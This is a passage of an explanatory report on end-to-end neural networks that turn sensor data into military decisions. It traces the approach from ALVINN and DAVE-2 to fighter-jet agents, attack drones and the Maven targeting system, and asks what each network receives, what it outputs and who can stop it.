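# End-to-end deep learning from raw sensor data to military decisions: how it works, what it leaves out and how to judge it

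## What an end-to-end system replaces

An end-to-end system is a neural network trained as a whole to turn raw sensor data into a decision. Raw sensor data are the pixels, radar returns or radio samples that a sensor records, before any interpretation. In military use, the decision may be a manoeuvre, a cue to fire, a ranked target or a plan. The established alternative is the modular pipeline, a chain of separately built steps, each with a result that a person can inspect. Researchers developed the end-to-end approach mostly on cars and video games, and much of the published evidence about it still comes from those two areas.

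### A vehicle on a road, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone is filming a road when a vehicle drives into view. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) A detector, today usually a neural network, searches each video frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a vehicle. It gives each box a score between 0 and 1, say 0.87. Higher scores mean stronger detections, but a score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. The sensor operator sees the box on the screen and can tell at a glance whether it surrounds a vehicle or a barn.

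A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a track, an estimate of one object's position and motion over time with a stated uncertainty. It predicts where the vehicle should be in the next frame, looks for a box near that point and corrects its estimate. If the vehicle drives under trees, the uncertainty grows from perhaps 10 metres to 100 until the detector finds the vehicle again. The operators who keep the track list read these estimates, as does anyone who has to point another sensor at the same spot.

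Identification labels the track by vehicle type, such as truck or bus, and separately as military or civilian and friendly or not. An image analyst checks the label against the video. Fusion then combines the track with reports from other sources, such as a ground radar, an intercepted radio signal or the positions that friendly units send in, so that the vehicle appears only once in the common picture. The watch officer in the operations centre works from this picture.

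In the next step, threat assessment, software or an intelligence officer estimates what the vehicle could do and to whom. Here the vehicle is alone, but it is heading for a bridge that a friendly convoy will cross within the hour. Planners or planning software then propose a course of action, such as keeping the drone overhead and holding the convoy for twenty minutes. The commander reads the plan, can ask to see anything that led up to it, and approves it, rejects it or waits.

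Specialists in data fusion commonly sort these steps by the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL) model, which puts signals at level 0, single objects at level 1, situations at level 2 and consequences at level 3. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* places scene understanding and the analysis of an opponent's force structure at level 2. Level 3 was called "threat assessment" before it became "impact assessment".

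Engineers can divide the chain into even smaller steps. *The standard exchange of motion indicators by image-based trackers* (Randall and Antonisse, 2011) describes a video tracker with five stages, from cleaning up the image to linking tracks into a network. Each stage has a standard interface, so a developer can replace it with a better one. Such interfaces carry plain data. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, a software vendor's reference page, shows that one standard format for reporting moving targets in video has fields for the corners of the box around a target, a confidence level, and the target's history and location.

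If an interface has no field for a piece of information, no later step can recover it, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out. The drone's video may show the vehicle riding low on its springs, but if the detector passes on only a box, a label and a score, the planner will receive no sign that the vehicle is heavily loaded. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that perception modules may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with good planning. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that errors also accumulate from one step to the next. These papers are all about cars, but the problems they describe aren't specific to driving.

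### How a network learns

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It is built from neurons. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, defines a neuron as a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, for example one that lets a signal through only if it is positive. A deep network connects many layers of neurons in series. The paper explains that these layers learn during training which features of an image matter for the task, which is a great convenience because nobody has to work them out by hand.

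Training needs a measure of error, the loss: a single number that grows with the distance between the network's output and the output its builders wanted. For a steering network the loss can be the average squared difference between the network's command a and the human driver's command a*, taken over N recorded images:

L = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ*)²

The gradient then gives, for every weight in the network, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. A procedure called backpropagation computes it, working from the output back to the first layer. The training program moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

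w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this with fresh examples a great many times. Nothing in the procedure refers to roads or vehicles. Whatever lowers the loss stays in the network, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

A policy, written π, is the function from what a system observes to what it does. In imitation learning, engineers train the policy to copy recorded human decisions, with a loss like the one above. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a numerical reward instead of recorded decisions. It acts, usually in a simulator, the reward measures how well it did, and training shifts it towards actions that bring in more reward over time. Both methods depend on human judgement, because people have to collect good demonstrations for the first and define the reward for the second.

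### One loss or several

Write o for the raw sensor data and a for the decision output. In the drone example, let f turn video into tracks, let g turn tracks into an identified and assessed picture, and let h turn that picture into a proposed plan. The pipeline is

a = h(g(f(o)))

and its builders tune each part against a yardstick of its own. A loss L_f compares the tracks with the vehicle's true path, L_g compares the assessment with the verdict of good analysts, and L_h compares the plan with a plan that experts consider sound. The end-to-end system is

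a = π(o)

with one loss, L_a, on a alone. Since L_f and L_g no longer exist, training does nothing to favour an accurate track for its own sake. The network may still form something like a track internally, if that helps to get a right, but it has no need to form it in one place or in a shape that anyone could recognise.

In both formulas, a is only the system's output. The owner of either kind of system can decide separately whether a commander must approve that output before it takes effect.

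The term "end-to-end" does not always mean the bare a = π(o), and Guan and colleagues call it "increasingly overloaded". It covers two properties that a buyer or reviewer should keep apart: joint training, and the absence of any readable intermediate result. To see how a system can have joint training and still show its steps, keep f, g and h as distinct parts of one network and train them all at once on a combined loss:

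L = L_a + λ_f L_f + λ_g L_g

The factors λ_f and λ_g set how much weight the intermediate results have in the loss. The gradient of L_a now runs back through h and g into f, so tracking becomes accurate where the plan depends on accuracy. The other two terms keep the tracks and the assessment in a form that a person can read and compare with the truth. Xu and colleagues call such designs "modular end-to-end", and many of the influential driving systems of recent years have this kind of structure.

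UniAD, a 2023 driving network, is the standard example. It combines detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one network trained to improve the final plan. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how its parts exchange "queries", lists of numbers that hold more information about each road user than a box and a label could. The planner works from these queries, and a box on a display is derived from them. The box is good evidence of what information the network had, but weaker evidence of what the plan was based on. The same review notes that UniAD's designers had tested it only against recorded drives, not with the network in control.

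At the other extreme is conditional imitation learning, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites as a method that skips the intermediate steps. It maps a camera image, a few measurements and an instruction such as "turn left" directly to a driving action, so a = π(o) describes it literally.

A system can also lack readable intermediate results without joint training. An engineer can take an image network that someone else has trained, freeze its weights, and train a small policy on its numerical outputs. The two parts are then trained separately, but no operator can read what passes between them. People also sometimes use "end-to-end" for a mission that an aircraft flies from take-off to landing without a pilot, which doesn't describe how the software works. A reviewer can therefore learn little from the word in a brochure, and has to find out which intermediate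 results the system puts out and whether its builders ever trained or scored those results against the truth.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest of the well-known end-to-end systems had military backing. ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The Office of Naval Research supported the work, as did DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, under a contract titled "Road Following". The network that Pomerleau (1989) describes in *ALVINN* is tiny by present standards. It had 1,217 inputs, made up of a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 points and one unit for the brightness of the road. These fed a middle layer of 29 neurons, followed by 46 outputs, 45 of which represented directions from sharp left to sharp right.

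Pomerleau trained ALVINN on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the correct direction. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather. A hand-built system from the same university had recently driven that course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, though on a faster computer.

The case for ALVINN was that it took little work to develop. After half an hour of training, the network could follow a road passably, whereas the university's vision groups had needed many months to write and tune their algorithms. The comparison somewhat understates the work behind ALVINN, because someone first had to build the road simulator, which had nearly 200 parameters for features such as road width, shadows and obstacles. Much of the manual work had moved from the processing steps to the training data.

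Even so, the programmer no longer chose what to look for in the image. When Pomerleau trained the network on roads of a single width, the middle neurons became filters for whole roads at particular positions. When he varied the width, a typical neuron responded only to the left edge of the road. With 29 neurons, he could still work this out from diagrams of the weights, although he found the camera weights of one of the more complex neurons hard to interpret. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver in under five minutes, without simulated roads, an early case of imitation learning.

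Deep reinforcement learning also removed the need for correct answers in training. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind trained networks to play seven Atari 2600 games. The input was the last four screen images, which the researchers first shrank, cropped and turned grey. For each possible joystick action, the network estimated the total future reward if the player took it, with later rewards counting for less. The policy was to take the action with the highest estimate. The training signal was the change in the game score, and points could come thousands of time steps after the action that earned them. The method beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

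By 2015 the company had extended the work to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that the network did better than previous machine-learning methods on 43 of them. In more than half of the 49, it reached over 75 per cent of a professional player's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero.

Most earlier successes of reinforcement learning on images had relied on hand-designed features. Here the same design and settings worked for boxing, shooting and car racing games, without anyone specifying what a ball or an opponent was. In Breakout, the system learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. This was strong evidence that a network could form its own intermediate steps. But games made this easy because the score is automatic and a player can lose any number of times without harm, and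 military decisions rarely have either advantage.

NVIDIA, the chip maker, brought the approach back to road driving with DAVE-2 (later PilotNet). Its predecessor, DAVE, was a small DARPA project of about 2004 in which a radio-controlled car learned from hours of human driving to get through an alley full of junk. DAVE crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. DAVE-2 had far more data and computing power. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it on the steering of human drivers, from a collection of about 72 hours of driving. The input was the image from a single front camera, and the output was a steering command, expressed as the inverse of the turning radius so that driving straight ahead was zero.

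If the network learned only from good driving, the car would slowly drift off the road, because the network would never have seen how to steer back. The team therefore added images showing the car off-centre or at an angle, each with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. Pomerleau had warned of the same problem in 1989.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time by the team's count, which excludes lane changes and turns from one road into another. If each intervention takes six seconds, as the team assumed for its simulator, that means a person takes over every five minutes. The car also covered 10 miles of a multi-lane highway without any intervention.

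Bojarski and colleagues argued against hand-built steps more explicitly than the earlier work had. They wrote that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because people can interpret them, which doesn't guarantee the best overall performance. They showed that the first layers of their network picked out the outline of an unpaved road, although no one had labelled road outlines for it, while an image of a forest with no road produced mostly noise. This supports their claim that the network found useful features for itself. Their further claim, that such systems would drive better than modular ones, was a prediction, and the paper doesn't compare the two. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the team's retrospective, lists whether they would among the questions the project started with. Xu and colleagues judged that single networks of this type later struggled with rare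 situations and with the move to new surroundings.

Bojarski and colleagues designed five layers of the network to extract features from the image and the next three to act as the steering controller. They reported that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the two functions, and they listed methods for verifying the network's robustness as future work.

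## Finding out what the network receives and returns

DAVE-2's builders could state its limits in one sentence: a camera image went in and a steering command came out. Few military systems come with such a plain description. In an announcement, "the AI" may mean a sensor, the software that processes its data, one or more neural networks and the ordinary code around them. Anyone who has to judge such a system should start by locating the part that learned its behaviour from data. Four questions help to do this:

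- What enters the network? It may be pixels, but also tracks, text or a simulated signal.
- What did other software compute before that point?
- What leaves the network: a control command, a cue to fire, a ranking, a plan?
- Who or what can stop that output before it takes effect?

The questions correspond to the parts of a short formula. Let o again be the raw sensor data, and let p stand for everything that other software does to them first. The network π receives x = p(o) and returns a = π(x). A final check s, which may be a person or a program, passes, changes or blocks a. What the aircraft or weapon actually does is then

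u = s(π(p(o)))

If the preprocessing p only crops and scales an image, the network still works from raw sensor data. If p contains a detector and a tracker, the network takes the tracker's output as its input, and a reviewer can compare the tracks with the target's true path.

The quickest way to identify x would be to read the interface specification, the engineers' list of what passes from one component to the next. For a network that works from tracks, it lists fairly few quantities, each with a name and unit, such as the distance to the target in metres. A network that works from a raw grey camera image of 640 by 480 points instead receives 307,200 brightness values, none of which means anything by itself. An engineer can tell the two kinds of input apart in a minute. The reviewer should also ask whether the system records x in use, because without that record nobody can later distinguish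 a bad decision from a reasonable decision based on a bad track.

Rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may shoot, need particular care because they can be part of either x or s. If they are part of x, they affect the output only as far as the network has learned in training to respond to them. If they are part of s, a separate program checks every output against them, so they are enforced whatever the network returns, provided that the check works.

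### Fighter aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16D on which the US Air Force tests automation. In 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in it during a simulated dogfight with a crewed F-16 while software from the company Shield AI did the flying, as Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) recalls. Both aircraft were real, but the software did not have to find its opponent. Brigadier General James Valpiani, at the time DARPA's programme manager for this work, told the magazine Aerospace America that the agents in DARPA's earlier X-62A flights had "perfect" information and dealt with simulations, not live sensors. ("Agent" is the industry's word for the software that flies the aircraft.)

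The magazine does not explain how the agents got this information. If the opponent is a real aircraft, it can report its own position by radio. Whatever the method, no track ever dropped out or jumped to the wrong aircraft. The flights were evidence about manoeuvring against an opponent whose position was known. DARPA's page *AIR*, on the follow-on programme Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, lists "fully-integrated sensors" among the research problems that earlier work had avoided.

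In late 2025 the X-62A flew a missile-evasion agent in the Have Remy project. Lockheed Martin's research arm, Skunk Works, built the agent with students of the Air Force Test Pilot School and announced the result in February 2026. There was no real missile. The crew received a simulated missile warning, and the aircraft then evaded without the pilot's control. The agent's work therefore began after detection, although Defense One writes that the onboard AI "detected the missile". In combat a warning sensor would have to detect the missile first, and a good evasive manoeuvre would be of little use if the warning came too late.

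In Have Remy, the agent's output went straight to the aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the agent had direct control in more than 100 test points, after billions of simulated missions. The students gave feedback on monitoring algorithms that measure how closely the agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could be part of s if it can take control away when the two diverge, but the company does not state whether it can.

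In the HAVE HEAT tests in April 2026, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin gave an agent a real sensor, the Legion Pod infrared search-and-track system. The X-62A carried the pod, and the target was a live T-38 jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) explains that such pods let a fighter detect, track and target other aircraft without radar. The agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, too few to establish how reliable it is. The published accounts describe its input differently. Kohler (2026), in the Air Force's account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, writes that the agents could ingest "live infrared sensor data". Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) refers to "targeting information" and describes how the pod tracks the T-38 and feeds data to the agent.

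The agent very probably received a track or something close to one, an inference based on the pod's purpose, which is to find and follow targets. The pod could also have passed on a heat image or a list of hot spots, either of which could fairly be called "live infrared sensor data". Given an image, the network itself would have had to tell a jet from a sunlit cloud. The pod does that before it produces a track, so an agent that received one only had to fly the X-62A to the right place.

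HAVE HEAT's output was a manoeuvre into an intercept position, and none of the three accounts mentions a cue to fire. A photograph in DefenseScoop shows two crew members leaving for one of the flights, so people on board could presumably have taken over. In parallel tests called HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Air Force tried out safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, using an agent from another supplier. Kohler gives no results for these rules. If such rules run outside the agent, they don't depend on anyone understanding how it works.

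AIR has since moved to aircraft much closer to those in the operational fleet. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had controlled an F-16 fitted with the VENOM kit, which connects to the jet's flight controls and mission systems without changing its core software. A test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. A cockpit switch transfers control between the human and the AI. DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors had built the agents.

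Valpiani stressed that these agents must use "exactly the same sensors" as the rest of the fleet and have the same gaps in their knowledge as a human pilot. That doesn't make the input raw, because a fighter pilot sees radar returns only after the aircraft's computers have processed them. The agent probably receives much the same processed picture, since the kit connects to the mission systems and leaves the core software in place. Valpiani also claimed that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI air combat had used some simulation in place of the real experience. HAVE HEAT fits that claim only partly, because its sensor and target were real.

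The July announcement reports controlled flight but no combat. The plan is to start with dogfighting, move on to one-against-one engagements at growing distances, and build up to four against four, adding electronic warfare and simulated missiles at some point. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, AIR's new manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, calls the move from single aircraft to several a "planned evolution".

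The Swedish and German work is harder to classify. The defence company Helsing trained its agent, Centaur, by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent practises against itself. In 2025 Centaur flew a Gripen E, Saab's current fighter, over the Baltic Sea in a beyond-visual-range scenario. Helsing (2025) dates the flights to 28 May and 3 June. Saab's statement, in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E*, also puts the third flight, against a real Gripen D, on 3 June. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) places all three on 28 May, probably by mistake.

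Helsing writes that Centaur processes "native inputs" from the aircraft's sensors. These could equally be radar returns or tracks in the format that the Gripen's own computers use. Saab's statement mentions sensor data "to track the target aircraft", so either Centaur or something between it and the radar produced a track. Felstead lists the inputs as the mission plan, rules of engagement, sensor data, and command-and-control tasks. He is describing the whole product, and it is unclear whether the rules of engagement go into the network or into a separate check on its output.

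In one experiment, Saab switched off the command-and-control data, the information and orders that reach the aircraft from outside, in some runs. An agent that does about as well without this data can't depend on it much. Saab published no results from these runs.

Centaur controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres but only cued the pilot to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. The check on firing was stronger, because no missile could be launched until the pilot acted, whereas a pilot could override a manoeuvre only once it had begun. Felstead lists target engagement and missile delivery among Centaur's outputs, so the pilot's part in firing may have been a condition of the trial rather than a limit of the product. Saab announced further flights for the rest of 2025, perhaps with two aircraft against one or two against two.

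### Ground vehicles and attack drones

Scout AI, a Californian start-up, comes closest to claiming a weapon that goes from camera to action. Its Fury software is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, in New Atlas, gives the example of an order to find the red vehicle, where the software works out how to do it. Fury relies mainly on simple cameras, and it sends commands to each vehicle's existing flight or drive controls rather than current to a motor. The same was true of DAVE-2's steering command, and it doesn't count against the claim.

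The 2026 demonstration had more layers than this suggests. According to the technology site TechSpot, retelling a report in Wired, someone entered a command phrase and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (weights) planned the mission. It delegated parts of the plan to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. These smaller models sent commands to the drive systems and to separate flight-control AI. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

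There was at least one intermediate result between the order and the explosion: the plan that the large model passed to the small ones. A person may be able to read this plan, since models of this family work in language, but neither account covers that or states whether the small models detected the truck in the camera image themselves or received a bounding box from a separate detector. The evidence is one demonstration by the company, against one truck, with no published failure rate.

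Accounts differ on who could stop the strike. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, told New Atlas that the software "keeps the human at the center". TechSpot reports that the drone received "computational clearance" to detonate and that no human intervened in real time. Both can be true if the human's part ends with giving the order. The company's technology chief, Collin Otis, said that the software operates under defined rules of engagement, but he did not specify whether a model interprets them or a separate program enforces them. Scout AI estimates that the system needs at least another year of development before it is ready to deploy.

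Most AI on drones in Ukraine does a narrower job. A pilot selects a target on the video, and the software locks on to it and steers the drone for the last part of its flight. Two reports from 2026 claim that drones have attacked targets that no person had selected.

The claim that surfaced in June is about a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten drones in "Terminator mode" had flown to the front line and attacked whatever they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video, and reports that his company has not repeated the trial. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, people later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that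 the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy did make the claim, but the evidence for the test is his word, and he develops such drones. The deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones filmed afterwards. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no system that selects and attacks targets by itself. If the claim is true, nobody could have stopped the drones, but the claim does not indicate what kind of network they carried.

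The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better but also has gaps. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians there. Kramer (2026) reported the case for *The New York Times* in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, based on interviews with drone experts, Ukrainian officers and the forensic team. In their account, operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick out its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and exploded. If this account is right, the deaths resulted from a navigation failure and don't show how well the software could tell one kind of target from another.

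Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones from these attacks, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia computer module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the modules were Jetson Orins, which sell for a few hundred dollars. So it is well established that some of the drones carried a computer able to run a neural network. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the story, notes that the published pictures do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

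The rest depends on what Ukrainian officials told the reporters. They said that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted. In the module they found terrain images for keeping the drone on course, and code that revealed which types of target the drone had been trained to recognise. The lack of an antenna rules out a pilot steering by radio, but not guidance by fibre-optic cable or preset coordinates, which Kramer lists among the usual methods. The module's contents are stronger evidence, but outside experts would need a copy to check them.

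If the officials are right, the drone flew its mission without a pilot but was probably not end-to-end. It navigated by comparing the ground with stored images, recognised objects of particular types, and steered towards one of them. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that it was a preprogrammed tool, trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. That sounds like a modular pipeline running without human oversight. The investigators may have been able to identify the target types because recognition was a separate step with its own labels.

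### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting, works on a much larger scale and keeps its steps separate. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, interviews in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished documents from Palantir, the company that integrates the system. Much of its account therefore comes from people who built or worked on the system.

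In the first step, detection, computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes BAS-T, a family of these algorithms that finds objects such as towed artillery, radars and missile launchers in optical or radar images. After a satellite pass, the detections appear in real time as a layer in Maven that the whole staff can see. Human analysts validate the labels, but because the layer is live, an officer may well see a box before an analyst has checked it.

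The platform then combines the detections with other sources on a single map. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Another layer uses a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. The language model's input is thus the output of other networks. If the detector misses a launcher, the launcher will be missing from that input unless it appears in another source.

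A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for a strike. Users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS does not specify whether this algorithm is a neural network, and a reviewer shouldn't assume that it is, because ordinary code can sort a list by arrival time. A user then selects an option and orders the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes this policy statement and also notes that decision-support systems like this can automate steps that follow a decision, such as writing the order and sending it to a unit. A person's approval can therefore stop a strike only if it is required before the order is sent.

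Maven's parts are separate enough for the Pentagon to try to replace one of them, the language model, which has so far been Anthropic's Claude. CSIS reports that in 2026, after a dispute over permitted uses, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in their work for it, and that Anthropic is challenging the order in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that switching on another model was not easy, because fitting one into classified networks takes a lot of work. But nobody has to retrain the detectors to make the change. A single network trained to turn images into strike options would have no separate language model to replace.

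### Where the learned part begins

The table gives the answers to the four questions, as far as the public evidence goes. "Probably" marks an inference.

| System | What enters the network | What came before | What leaves it | Who or what can stop it | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier X-62A agents | "Perfect" information | Simulation in place of live sensors | Manoeuvres | Unclear | DARPA's manager, in Aerospace America |
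| Have Remy | A simulated missile warning | The warning itself | Direct control of the aircraft | Crew on board; role of the monitor unclear | Maker (Lockheed Martin); Defense One |
| HAVE HEAT | Live infrared data, probably a track | Probably detection and tracking in the pod | Manoeuvres to intercept | Probably the crew | Air Force (Kohler); maker (Lockheed Martin) |
| AIR agent on a VENOM F-16 | Probably the jet's processed sensor picture | Probably the jet's own sensor processing | Flight control | Pilot, by a switch | DARPA; its manager, in Aerospace America |
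| Centaur | "Native" sensor inputs, plan, rules, outside data | Unclear | Manoeuvres, cues to fire | Safety pilot; the pilot fires | Makers (Helsing; Saab, in ASDNews); Felstead |
| Fury | Camera images and an instruction | A larger model's plan; perhaps a detector | Commands to existing controls | Nobody in real time in the demonstration | Maker, through TechSpot and New Atlas |
| Ten Ukrainian drones | Probably camera images | Unclear | Attack on whatever is found | Nobody after launch | One developer, through AVBrief and others |
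| Zaporizhzhia drone | Camera images | A preset destination and stored terrain images | Probably recognised objects, which then guide the steering | Nobody after launch | Ukrainian officials, through Kramer; Nvidia for the computer only |
| Maven: detectors | Satellite images, drone video | Image processing | Boxes and labels | Analysts | CSIS; Field Artillery Association |
| Maven: language model | Detections, documents, questions | Detection and fusion | Summaries, possible courses of action | The user | CSIS, from Palantir and former officials |

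There is direct testimony that the learned decision-making started from processed or simulated data in the earlier X-62A agents, in Have Remy and in Maven's language model. The same is very likely true of HAVE HEAT and likely true of the VENOM F-16. The wording on Centaur is ambiguous. The Zaporizhzhia drone started from camera images but seems to have had a separate recognition step. So these systems usually apply learned decision-making to the output of conventional sensing, though for half of them the evidence is a press release or an inference from one.

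Training speed is another reason to expect this pattern in air combat. Antoine Bordes of Helsing told Felstead that the agent on the Gripen had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of flying experience in a few hours. Even if it took a full day, the simulations together ran about 18,000 times faster than real time. Simulating positions and speeds at that rate takes far less computation than simulating realistic radar returns or infrared images. Tracks are therefore the more likely input for Centaur, though this isn't proof.

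In their announcements, Lockheed Martin, Helsing and DARPA write of a "sensor-to-action loop", "full machine control" and autonomous flight, but don't call these agents end-to-end. Like the looser use of "end-to-end", these phrases describe the mission rather than the network. Autonomy doesn't require a neural network. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems of the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles automatically using hand-written expert rules. Early Tomahawk missiles navigated by matching the terrain below them with stored maps, much as the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly did.

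Some networks do act directly on raw sensor data, but the clear examples aren't weapons. ALVINN and DAVE-2 steered from camera images, and researchers have since flown racing drones using pixels alone. Among the military systems, Scout AI's Fury is the best candidate. The company could show whether it qualifies by publishing what Fury's smaller models receive and whether any detector runs before them.

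A network that starts from tracks can still be hard to judge. In the example of the vehicle on the road, such a network would receive the tracker's output and return a plan, without producing an identification or threat assessment that anyone could read. The reviewer could establish where the vehicle was, but not what the network had treated it as.

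## How a network learns to turn sensor data into action

An interface specification lists a network's inputs and outputs, but training determines how the network turns one into the other. To judge its behaviour, a reviewer needs to know whose decisions it was trained to copy or what reward it was trained to maximise, and under which conditions. Armed forces and their suppliers publish very little about this, but civilian researchers publish a great deal. Drone-racing research is especially useful because the drones fly fast using small computers and the teams describe their crashes.

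### Copying recorded decisions

The loss in imitation learning compares the network's actions with the expert's, but only in situations the expert encountered. A small steering mistake puts the car slightly off-centre, where the network had few examples to learn from, so another mistake becomes more likely.

Ross and Bagnell calculated how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs 0 if all is well and up to 1 if it isn't. Suppose also that the policy π disagrees with the expert π* at an average rate of ε, measured on the expert's own situations. If J is the expected total cost, then

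J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

Suppose a policy has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, and a mistake spoils every step from then on. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, there is a 0.001 chance that a mistake at step 1 spoils all 100 steps, the same chance that one at step 2 spoils 99, and so on. The expected loss is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5 steps. But the same average error rate is possible if all the mistakes occur at the start. In this worst case, the policy fails at step 1 in a tenth of all runs and makes no mistakes later, so it loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps on average, which is εT². A network that agrees with the expert 99.9 per cent of the time can thus waste a tenth of the task, and if the task is twice as long, the bound is four times as high. This is only an upper limit, and the loss can be lower where many mistakes do little harm, as on a wide, empty road.

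The standard remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The engineers let the half-trained policy act, record the situations it gets into, and ask what the expert would have done in each. They add these answers to the training data, train again and repeat. The total extra penalty for mistakes is then of the order of εT, which is 0.1 in the example, if the expert could recover from a single mistake within a step or so. If recovery takes five steps, the figure is nearer 0.5. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, where a low rate may be harder to reach. DAVE-2's off-centre images were an easier substitute for this procedure.

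*Crazyflow* (2026), a paper on a drone simulator, describes training a policy to steer a small drone to goal positions using camera images and motion-sensor readings. The researchers made a three-dimensional reconstruction of their flight room, rendered the training images from it, and trained the policy with a method similar to DAgger. Training took about 14 minutes, and the real drone then reached ten goals in a row while a workstation did the computing over a radio link. In a simulator, the expert can be a program that has access to the drone's exact position and can supply as many corrections as needed. For military judgements, officers have to supply the corrections, for situations that may never have occurred while a person was in charge. A reviewer should ask how many of the training examples came from the network's own mistakes, and who corrected them.

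*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a different failure. Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a network can use the light to predict braking in the recordings almost perfectly, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. When this network controls the car, it brakes only if the car is already braking. Without the dashboard in the image, a network has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian in the road, and it drives better even though it predicts the recordings less accurately. The researchers produced the same effect in Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen.

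More recordings of the same sort don't help, since the light predicts braking just as well in all of them. A military network could make a similar mistake. Drone operators tend to zoom in on a vehicle once they suspect it, so a network that copies their target choices could learn to treat any vehicle in close-up as a target. It would appear to match the operators' choices very well until it had to choose where to zoom.

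### Images and words into action tokens

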